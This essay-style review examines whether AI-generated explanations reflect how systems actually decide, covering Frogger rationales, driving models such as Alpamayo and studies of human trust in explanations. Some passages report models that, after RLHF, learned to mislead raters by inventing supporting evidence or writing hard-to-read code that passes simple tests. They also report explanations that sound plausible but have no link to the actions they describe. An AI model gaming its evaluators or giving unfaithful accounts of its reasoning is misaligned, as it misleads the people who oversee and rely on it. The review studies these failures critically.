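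Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, including Mark Riedl, who had also worked on the Frogger papers, built a filter of this kind in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2022). They gave GPT-3, then a leading language model, questions with their answers and a few sample explanations, and had it write more. Crowdworkers often preferred GPT-3's explanations to the human-written ones in existing datasets, but found many of them unacceptable. So the team collected yes-or-no judgements on several candidates for each question and trained a second model to pick out the ones people would accept.

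Such a filter is useful for errors that readers can see, and it could have removed the Frogger rationales that mentioned objects not on the board. It can't learn to detect errors that readers miss, and in those cases it may select whichever false reason sounds best.

Even when people could in principle check a model's outputs, training can make them approve more of those outputs without making more of them correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. People had a few minutes per item to judge either computer programs or answers to questions about long passages. After RLHF, the models convinced them more often but did not get more of the tasks right. The approval rate for wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points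 for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, some had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and others to write hard-to-read programs that passed simple tests.

Those models are old, and stronger ones may make fewer of the underlying mistakes. But the weakness lies partly in the raters, and later work gives little reason to think it has gone away. Participants in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues could not pick out invented facts, so training a generator on their ratings would have done little to stop it from inventing them.

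Replacing people with language models doesn't clearly help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose the better of two summaries. When the models gave only a verdict, padding a summary with redundant text raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. A generator trained on such verdicts would learn to pad. Making the models record their evidence before scoring cut the shift to 2 points or less, though the paper gives no confidence intervals and larger models may behave differently.

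A designer could instead reward explanations that help readers predict the agent's next move. That move depends on the agent's policy, so the generator's training would include some information about the agent, which approval alone does not provide. But for the agent on the fixed route, a generator could still earn the reward with an explanation that suggests a north-south pattern and gives a false reason for it.

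## Do driving models act on the reasons they state?

In Frogger, one program chose the move and another explained it, so the explanation could not affect the move. Several newer driving systems use one model to write a reason and then plan the car's path, with the reason as one of the inputs. The reason could therefore affect the driving, and two evaluations from 2026 tested whether it does.

### From commentary to control

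*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset of explanations that people wrote for drivers' actions. The paper compared two kinds of explanation generator. One produced rationalizations that were not tied to the parts of the image the car's controller used. For the other, the team aligned the generator's attention with the controller's. This keeps an explanation close to what the controller attended to, but it doesn't establish how the controller used that information.

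Wayve, a British self-driving software company, went back to spoken commentary with LINGO-1 (2023). The model learned from what expert drivers said about their driving, much as the Frogger generator learned from players. It commented on the road but did not drive. LINGO-2 (2024) did both. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning it takes in camera images and text and produces both text and physical actions.

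### Where Alpamayo's reasons come from

Both 2026 evaluations include Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models from the chip maker NVIDIA. The company described the first of them in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). If x is the scene (the camera images and the car's recent motion), c is the reason and a is the planned path, the model works in this order:

p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

This is the explain-then-predict order. But the last term contains x as well as c, so the part of the model that plans the path receives both the scene and the words, and could produce a good path without using the words.

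To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments with explanations. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the explanations, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. A human annotator first watches the two seconds before the driver did something new, and lists whatever might matter, such as a stopped car ahead. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a reason that draws on the list. GPT-5 follows a similar procedure, but also receives the car's recorded path.

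The two stages help keep later events out of the reasons, which the Frogger corpora failed to do. But the annotators still know the action before they explain it, and they weren't driving. If a driver braked because a passenger shouted, an annotator with only the video and the car's data would have to attribute the braking to something on the road. As with the photographs of people's activities, the training text is a plausible account of why somebody else acted.

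The writers knew what happened next, which should, if anything, make the planner more likely to use their words. If a car could either wait behind a parked van or pass it, a reason that begins "nudge left" indicates that the driver passed it, so a network trained to imitate that driver would do better by using the reason. Even so, NVIDIA found imitation insufficient, because a model trained this way could cite causes that weren't in the scene or plan a path that contradicted its stated reason.

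### Rewarding words that match the path

To fix this, NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning in which one of the rewards was for consistency between the stated reason and the planned path. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the manoeuvre described in the reason. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't identify a manoeuvre in the text. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37%.

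A model can earn this reward even if its path doesn't depend on its words. A model that chose a path from the images alone and then described that path correctly would score 1 every time. Commit2Drive and other recent proposals try to make the path depend on the words.

The consistency check also covers only the stated action, so "nudge left because of the cones" and "nudge left because of the dog" get the same reward. For a separate reward, a large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 on how well it agrees with the reason in the dataset. This encourages the driving model to name the cause an annotator would have named. Neither reward tests whether the stated cause is what made the planner choose the path.

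NVIDIA also offers evidence that reasons improve driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six attempts by its smallest model came within 0.87 metres of the human driver's path when the model had trained on reasons, and within 0.99 metres when it had trained on paths alone. The reasons are therefore useful for training, but perhaps the network only learned from them to detect cones and parked vans. If so, it might plan just as well without access to its stated reason.

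NVIDIA makes larger claims for these explanations in its publicity. *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) says that the explanations from the company's Alpamayo 1.5 model establish "causal reasoning that improves safety auditing and builds trust", and gives this example: "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones." The company's *LLM Info* describes the models' decisions as "inspectable and auditable" because a causal explanation accompanies each path.

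According to the second page, Alpamayo models run in the cloud, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. A wrong explanation is therefore more likely to mislead an engineer than a passenger, but it could also spread to the models that developers train. NVIDIA's guide to the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, lists writing reasons for developers' own video clips as one of the model's uses. When used this way, the model explains driving it had no part in, which makes it a rationalization generator in the original sense.

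Part of the claim about auditing holds even without any coupling between the stated reason and the path. An auditor who has both can search for cases where they disagree and inspect those first. But if they agree, the auditor still doesn't know whether the cones affected the path.

### Changing the reason and keeping the scene

In the preprint *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether a driving model's path depends on the content of its stated reason. An earlier team had compared models trained with and without reasoning and suggested that the reasoning was a by-product. Manalu and colleagues instead changed the wording of the reasoning within trained models, using the released versions of Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION.

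They measured changes in the path by average displacement error (ADE). A planned path is a series of H positions, w₁ to w_H, at regular times. For two paths a and a′,

ADE(a, a′) = (1/H) Σ ‖w_i − w′_i‖

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the positions that two paths give for the same moment. If one path drifts steadily from the other and ends 3 metres to its left, the ADE is about 1.5 metres. Researchers usually compare a model's path with a human driver's, so a large value means an error. Manalu and colleagues compared two paths from the same model, so in their study a large value means only that the plan changed.

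The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a scene and record its reason and its path.
2. Edit the reason. Some edits change the decision, for example by turning a nudge to the left of a truck into a nudge to the right. Others delete the reason or replace it with a row of dots.
3. Put the edited reason back into the same model with the same images, let it plan again, and measure how far the path has moved.
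4. Repeat this with a harmless paraphrase of the original reason, and subtract the result. Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, and this removes that part of the effect.
5. Divide by the displacement that results from blanking the model's cameras, to put the answer on a scale that suits each model.

The table gives the results as percentages of the blanking effect, calculated from the average displacements in metres. The last three columns show the edits that changed the decision.

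| Model and driving data | Reason deleted | Dots | Another scene's decision | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

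Rewriting a model's stated decision had at most 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras. Alpamayo-1.5 had the highest percentage. Its path moved by an average of 0.64 metres when the decision was rewritten, compared with 3.28 metres when the cameras were blanked.

Whether 0.64 metres is a weak response depends on the edit. If a car obeyed an instruction to pass half a metre to the right of its lane's centre instead of half a metre to the left, its path would move by a metre at most. Obeying an instruction to stop can change the path much more. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second and planning 6.4 seconds ahead, as Alpamayo does, braking to a halt over four seconds instead of carrying on would change the path by an average of about 16 metres. The reported averages combine edits to speed and direction. Unless almost all the edits called for small sideways shifts or the cars were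 moving very slowly, an average of 0.64 metres means that the models mostly kept to their original plans. Separate results for stops and sideways shifts would settle this better than the comparison with blanked cameras.

Keeping to the original plan may also be safer. If someone changes a model's text to "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should still stop. A weak response to false reasons is therefore not a driving fault, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the stated reasons as a record of what the plan depended on.

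An explanation can also be accurate without affecting the driving. A speedometer is a good guide to a car's speed, even though moving its needle by hand won't change the speed. Similarly, a model might choose a path from the images and then correctly report what in them had mattered. It would fail the editing test because the path never depended on the words. Manalu and colleagues require a trustworthy explanation to affect the path, which is stricter than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. A low score in the table therefore doesn't prove that a stated reason is false, and one has to check separately whether it correctly explains the driving.

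Removing Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason moved its planned path only 5 millimetres further than paraphrasing the reason did. A false reason changes the plan somewhat, but the model seems able to plan without its own reason.

### Saying left and going left

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in the unedited reasons with that of the planned path. They used a language model to find the reasons that announced a move left or right, then checked which side the path ended on.

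AutoVLA's driving matched its stated plan in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the same as a coin toss.

The AutoVLA result shows that a model's words can match its path without having much effect on it. The two match more than nine times out of ten, but inserting another scene's decision moved the path only about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the reason moved the path by 45 centimetres, and replacing it with dots moved it by 39, so the planner needs some text in that position but depends little on its meaning. The most likely explanation for the agreement is that both the words and the path follow from the scene, or from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives.

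The poor results for the Alpamayo models are harder to interpret, because many of their announced moves are probably small. The published examples are nudges past trucks and barricades. If a car nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right, it still finishes well to the right of where it was pointing at the start, so a test based on the end of its path counts the move as contradicting the announcement. AutoVLA's announced moves seem to be real turns, since its typical "left" path ended 7 metres away from its typical "right" path.

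Even with bends in the road, the "left" paths should end a little further left than the "right" ones, provided bends are equally common in both groups and the cars haven't yet returned to the middle of their lanes. The gap between the medians was 27 centimetres for Alpamayo-R1 and 1 centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5. A better test would measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane as it passes the truck.

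At least one user has described mismatches that measurement error can't explain. In an online discussion of the first Alpamayo model, dedarrow reported simulated drives in which the stated plan was to nudge left past a parked car, but the path curved right and caused a collision. This is one person's account, though it includes tests on two kinds of hardware.

#### Which Alpamayo did they test?

The model that NVIDIA released as Alpamayo-R1 isn't quite the one its paper describes. Manalu and colleagues state that it had only supervised training, and dedarrow cites an NVIDIA FAQ for the same point. So the 37% improvement belongs to a version that neither of them tested, and the 59 out of 121 can't count against the consistency reward. (NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model's documentation, explains that the company later dropped the "R1" from the name.)

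Alpamayo-1.5 did receive reinforcement learning, but it matched its announced direction no more often than Alpamayo-R1. It did respond to all three kinds of changed decision, whereas Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to this difference, but so may the newer underlying language model and several added functions listed in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), though Manalu and colleagues treat the two models as the same design with different final training. NVIDIA has also released Alpamayo 2 Super, which neither evaluation includes. It has about three times as many parameters and, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, also received reinforcement learning.

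### Taking the truck away

In a third test, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the stated reason. When a model's reason named an object, such as a stopped truck, they erased that object from every camera image with an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections. They then ran the model again and let it write a new reason and plan a new path. They prepared edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

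None of the new reasons implied that the missing object was still there, so the models don't just produce stock phrases about trucks when there is no truck on the road. However, the frog's generator would also pass this test, even when explaining the script that ignored the board.

A change in the path would be better evidence about the original reason. If a car swerves around a truck and still swerves when the truck is gone, the truck probably wasn't why it swerved, unless another obstacle required the same move. Manalu and colleagues inspected the paths by hand and found that they did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre was a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the stated manoeuvre became a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path barely changed.

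In that example, at least one of the two announcements must be wrong about the path. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how far the paths moved on average, so the test shows that such failures exist but not whether they are common.

### Do models that know the causes drive better?

In *CausalDriveBench*, a preprint from the month before, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general-purpose models about causes in 850 recorded street scenes. In their example, a car approaches a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and another car is parked on the right. The car proceeds because the light is green. The pedestrian has no effect yet but would if they stepped into the road, and the parked car has no effect. A model that understands the scene should be able to distinguish these three roles and work out what would change if the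 light were red.

The answers come from cause-and-effect diagrams that a language model drew and people reviewed. Reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams, which suggests that drawing them is hard even for a strong model. An independent annotator later checked 365 finished questions and disagreed with three of the recorded answers.

Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, had the best score on the 7,285 questions at 70.6%, where guessing would give 45.8%. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, worse than guessing. Some of the low scores reflect poor formatting, because the scoring program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong. ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right, apparently for this reason, but did well on the yes-or-no questions.

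Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, the model it builds on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward caused the drop by tying the model's reasoning to typical driving and penalising correct reasoning about unusual situations. If so, a reward meant to make explanations more trustworthy made the model worse at understanding causes. But they infer this from comparing three driving models with different rewards, and they didn't retrain any model to check.

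Across the 13 models, scores on the questions had little or no correlation with average displacement error (about −0.1 in the main text and about zero in the appendix). If understanding helped driving, the correlation would be clearly negative, since a lower error is better. With only 13 models, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly −0.6 to +0.5 around the first figure, so the study can't rule out a moderate link. Displacement from a recorded drive is also an imperfect measure of driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that it often misses collisions, rule-breaking and a model's ability to recover from its own mistakes.

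A correlation across models also doesn't show whether any one model acts on its reasons. Chembu and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking each model to plan again under a changed premise, such as a red light instead of a green one. ORION's path was essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89%. WiseAD adjusted its path appropriately in 49% of cases, and no other driving model did so in more than about 20%. The researchers used software to calculate the appropriate path, because there was no recording of how a driver would have responded to the changed premise. But the images still showed the green light, so, as with the edited reasons, it is sensible for a model to rely on its cameras over a contradictory sentence, even though it then fails the test.

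### Five false reasons at a green light

Chembu and colleagues also replaced models' reasons directly, but only for one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They inserted five false accounts, one at a time. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another described a red light that required emergency braking. In the other three, the car accelerated hard, turned left, or turned right.

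With camera images available, neither Alpamayo-1.5 nor a second driving model, OpenREAD, noticeably changed its path in response to any of the inserted texts. When the researchers masked the images, OpenREAD's paths began to diverge according to the text. Its planner can evidently use the text, but hardly does so when it has images of the road. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even without images or a record of its recent motion.

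This conflicts with the results of Manalu and colleagues, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changed decisions more than any other model. But in both studies, removing the reason made almost no difference to Alpamayo-1.5's path.

Manalu and colleagues have the stronger evidence on false reasons. They used 349 driving events instead of one, in the format NVIDIA built the model for, and they put the model's own reason back in to confirm that their method of inserting text worked. It is also odd that Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond at all when the inserted words were almost the only information it had left. Perhaps its planner received the text but did not use it in that scene, or perhaps the text never reached the planner. Running the same five accounts through the other team's procedure would help show which explanation is right.

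## How do such explanations change what readers believe and do?

An engineer who reads a driving model's stated reasons may act on them, whether or not they determined the model's behavior. An explanation can please its readers, make them trust the system more, or help them make better decisions, and one of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose a program advises a shopkeeper to order 300 umbrellas "because heavy rain is likely". The shopkeeper may like this explanation and trust the program more because of it, but still end up with more umbrellas than the shop can sell.

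Explanations can raise people's trust in a system even when they don't make it seem easier to predict. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes a study of 213 people using software based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings for a process in few trials. Explanations given as pictures, rules or ordinary language all raised total scores on a trust questionnaire, with no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.26). People who received an explanation rated the software as more reliable and competent, but their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was did not improve in the same way.

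### Reasons that carry no information

Researchers who ask whether people will accept any reason usually start with an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked each of them to let the experimenter go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some with an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the paper calls placebic. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

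| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but made no difference for a big one. Popular retellings tend to leave out the big-favour result, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) complains in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. He also points out how noisy the small-favour result is. The effect of the empty reason there is 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, and it depends on five people. Across both favours, the effect is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11.

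Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) reports three more studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason itself. The other two did not reproduce the original result, although the wording wasn't identical. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one the experiment is famous for.

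In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real one, or a placebic one, which gives no real reason. (An invented example of a placebic explanation is that the program recommends soup because its algorithm selected soup.) Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. But with about ten people per group, the study could have missed a difference of almost one standard deviation, so it shows little more than that the levels weren't obviously different.

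Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several of them. In one experiment, placebic explanations increased trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave placebic explanations than when it gave none.

Poor explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with three classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations didn't raise self-reported trust in any of them. They lowered trust in the most accurate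 classifier, and random explanations lowered trust in the 76% one.

These explanations failed because they looked wrong or odd to readers, a fault that training on human justifications is good at removing. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a rationalization generator's output, which they call "bogus" explanations because they are plausible but unfaithful. Participants had to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to follow their own intuition, and those who received bogus explanations followed the AI less often. Perhaps a plausible reason does little to sway someone who has just heard the song and formed an opinion.

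*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, concludes that the evidence contradicts the claim that explanations foster and calibrate trust. This seems too sweeping about fostering trust, since the optimisation study of 213 people shows that explanations can do so. The conclusion is fairer about calibrating trust, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants.

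### Better decisions through persuasion alone

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not the advice was right. This effect is easy to mistake for an improvement. Suppose the advice concerns a choice between two options and is right with probability r. Readers follow right advice with probability h and wrong advice with probability f. Anyone who rejects wrong advice picks the right option, so readers choose correctly with probability

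r · h + (1 − r) · (1 − f)

Now add a fluent justification to every piece of advice, and suppose it raises both h and f by the same amount, d. The probability of a correct choice changes by

r · d − (1 − r) · d = d(2r − 1)

Suppose the advice is right 75% of the time, and justifications make readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Readers' accuracy then rises by 5 points, even though the justifications contain no information about which advice to believe. Readers also accept 10 points more of the wrong advice, so they may be worse off where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine. Researchers therefore have to report separately what people do with wrong advice.

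*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studies explanations from language models. Participants judged a model's answers to problems. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, or a format labelled E+/−, apparently arguments both for and against the answer. People who couldn't solve a problem themselves were much better at judging the answers when they had any of these additions. If the model was usually right, part of that gain could come from the additions simply persuading people to accept its answers. The E+/− format gave the best performance with the least false trust.

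Readers made many errors even with the E+/− format. Among people who claimed to know the answer to a problem immediately, and so should have needed the least help, accuracy was 61.5% and the false-trust rate was 28.6%.

Reasoning traces may be especially hard to evaluate. In *State over Tokens* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues cite evidence that people fail to identify which parts of a trace led to which others. They worry that text resembling careful deliberation gives readers unwarranted confidence, but they present no user data of their own.

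Smoother prose can also be less informative. Hong and Roth compared two ways of presenting the part of a passage that had most influenced a model's answer. When they put the influential sentence into a fixed template, GPT-5-mini's predictions of the model's next answer improved by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another language model rewrote the evidence as fluent text, the predictions improved by only about 2 points. The reader was a machine, so the result only suggests what might happen with people.

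In a gamified experiment described in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants were more accepting of a deliberately less accurate AI if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry et al., 2024) reports that deceptive systems can amplify belief in misinformation by giving explanations. Rationalization generators are not designed to deceive in this way, but when the system being explained makes a mistake, the generator must likewise write a convincing case for a wrong answer.

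### Arguing for the wrong answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured the effect of such a case. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about everyday knowledge, and used the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Like a rationalization generator, it received the answer first and had to find reasons for it.

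In a preliminary test, four people compared arguments from four language models and picked the most believable one each time. GPT-4o received the most votes, so choosing it also resembled, on a small scale, training a model on readers' approval.

People then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings. The first column comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, and the other three summarise 3,000 new ratings.

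| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Everyday knowledge, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Everyday knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible", they take it as a hint that the answer is only plausible. Alternatively, the earlier raters may have used the scale differently.

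We can avoid that problem by comparing only the new ratings. Replacing an argument against an answer with one for it raised the average rating by 0.6 to 1.1 points. In the questions about social situations, wrong answers with supporting arguments even scored slightly higher than right answers with opposing arguments (2.81 versus 2.72).

The gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is the more important result for rationalization generators, because they argue for whatever answer the system has chosen. With no argument, right answers scored 1.8 points higher than wrong ones for social situations and 1.9 points higher for everyday knowledge. With an argument for each answer, the gap was about 1.0 in both cases. On average, readers could still tell right answers from wrong ones, but less clearly than without the arguments.

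Giving people both arguments didn't restore the gap either, although it helped with everyday knowledge (1.5 points). This seems to conflict with the success of E+/− in the 2026 experiment. The results probably differ because people already know the answers to common-sense questions, so arguments can do little except introduce doubt. But on a hard problem, the argument against an answer may be the first hint of what is wrong with it.

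The team also collected ratings from 17 language models. An argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings of it by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as it raised people's ratings. A developer who replaces human raters with language models may therefore get raters who are easier to persuade.

### Learning from a chess engine

Rationales can also teach people something. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, used rationales from Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than most people. Stockfish scores a position with a weighted sum of more than 100 factors, such as the danger to a king or whether a pawn can advance safely to the far side. Das and Chernova's program turns this score into text in four steps:

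1. Split the score for a move into its factors.
2. Put the factors on a common scale, using averages and standard deviations from 120 random positions.
3. Sort them by weight and keep the largest few.
4. Write a scripted sentence for each one, worded according to whether the factor counts for the move or against it.

The engine's own numbers determine the content of the explanation, and the program doesn't learn from anyone's justifications, so it isn't a rationalization generator. If Stockfish gave pawns less weight, the sentence about the pawn might disappear, and the recommended move might change as well. The explanation only partly accounts for the move, because Stockfish also looks many moves ahead.

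Sixty non-experts played nine short chess endgames a day for three days. Each day they played three games without help, three with any help their group was given, and three more without help. Only the unaided games counted, so the experiment measured what people had learned rather than how readily they followed advice. The first group never received help. The second saw the best move highlighted. The third also received rationales based on Stockfish's factors. The fourth received these rationales with additional facts that Das and Chernova had programmed by hand, such as that a capture, a check or a checkmate was available.

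Players given rationales based on Stockfish's factors alone didn't play significantly better than players given no help or highlighted moves. Players whose rationales included the additional facts won significantly more than both of those groups. They also chose better moves than players given no help, but not significantly better than players given highlights. The two rationale groups didn't differ significantly from each other. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

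The study shows that rationales can improve people's play, but not that the link to Stockfish's calculations produced the improvement. The additional facts suited the test because a perfect player could win every game in fewer than five moves, which made a possible checkmate the most useful thing to know about. A generator trained on players' commentary might have mentioned it too. Testing that would have required a fifth group whose rationales were convincing chess commentary with no connection to Stockfish's scores. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports a similar comparison using chess puzzles, in which people did better on tests after "actionable" explanations than after placebic ones, though an empty explanation is easier to beat than good commentary.

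Linking explanations to a program's scores is still useful. When the program plays better than its user, its scores contain knowledge that the user lacks, and text drawn from them can pass some of it on. A generator trained on players' comments can only pass on what players already say. The link also helps when the program is wrong. If Stockfish chose a bad move because it overvalued a pawn, a rationale built from its factors would include the pawn, and a strong player could object.

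People's impressions in this experiment again differed from their results. From the second day, the group given the additional facts rated its improvement significantly higher than the group given only Stockfish's factors did, though it wasn't playing significantly better.

### Readers who understand Q-learning

People who know how these agents work might be harder to impress. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 students on a university AI course, who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, with 83 people who had no knowledge of programming or AI.

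Like the 2017 satisfaction study, this one used three kinds of robot that made identical moves. One gave reasons written by a trained generator, one only announced its moves, and one displayed unlabelled Q-values. This time participants ranked the robots on five questions: how understandable, intelligent and friendly each was, how confident they were in its ability, and how willing they would be to give it another chance after a failure.

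The students ranked the robot with generated reasons above the one that announced its moves on all five questions (p < 0.001 each time). The other group clearly ranked it higher only for friendliness, and its difference in confidence wasn't significant (p = 0.362). When compared directly, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, so we can't conclude that studying AI makes people more susceptible. But it evidently didn't protect the students, who had more confidence in the robot that gave reasons even though both robots performed identically.

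The unlabelled numbers impressed both groups, for different reasons. The students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = 0.011). According to *Explainability Pitfalls*, they associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they couldn't fully understand them. People without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. This group didn't rank any robot as clearly more intelligent than the others, so the numbers did about as well on this question as a sentence giving reasons.

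The numbers were the agent's real Q-values, so accurate information can also produce unwarranted trust if readers can't interpret it. Tying an explanation to the computation doesn't help much unless the reader can tell what it means. (The reverse problem is that a dishonest designer could display false numbers, and few people would notice.)

Neither this study nor the Frogger studies asked people to make a decision. We know a fair amount about how text from these generators affects people's impressions of an agent, but much less about whether it would lead someone to leave a robot running when they should stop it.

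### Months of use

Even less is known about the effects of long-term use. Das and Chernova followed their players for three days, and Ehsan and colleagues' study took participants about half an hour. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* lists repeated use over time as a subject for future research.

Experience might correct some of these effects over several months. If the shopkeeper receives 100 recommendations a month and one in 20 is wrong, they will notice about five mistakes a month from unsold stock. By the end of the season, they should have a reasonable idea of how often to trust the program, whatever its explanations. They still couldn't tell from unsold umbrellas whether the program had really used the weather forecast. In other jobs, even the mistakes are hard to see. A manager who rejects a job applicant because of a program's convincing explanation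 will probably never find out how good the applicant was.

Familiarity might also make people read less carefully. Langer and colleagues argued that repeated exposure to a situation teaches people to respond to its form and ignore its content. To test this with written messages, they posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors, whom they expected to be used to formal correspondence, and to 40 people chosen at random from the telephone directory. Among the doctors, 11 of 20 (55%) returned the questionnaire when the covering letter had a conventional form, compared with 6 of 19 (32%) when it didn't. The other group showed no such preference (20% and 37%). The doctors' samples are so small that this evidence is as weak as the copying-machine result, but the idea is still worth testing on people who have read thousands of sentences about avoiding cars.

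In a long-term study, experimenters could occasionally give advice they know is wrong, with an equally fluent explanation, and compare how often people follow it in the first week and the sixth month. They could also record whether people still open the explanations. They could regularly take the system away for a day, as Das and Chernova did for a few games at a time, to test whether people had learned from the explanations or only learned to agree with them.

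## Is it deceptive, and do the law's duties to give reasons allow it?

Deceiving someone ordinarily means giving them a false belief on purpose. The Frogger generator has no purposes, so the charge can only apply to the people who build or use such systems. Ehsan and colleagues have a good answer to it, since both of their main papers state that rationales may not reveal how the agent decided. But people watching the frog see a first-person sentence about why it moved, without that caveat, and they may believe it. Most critics therefore object to the false belief, whether or not anyone intended it.

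### Explanations that placate

Lipton (2016) raised this objection before the Frogger papers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he warned against explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands". A designer who optimises for that, deliberately or not, may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had shown that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

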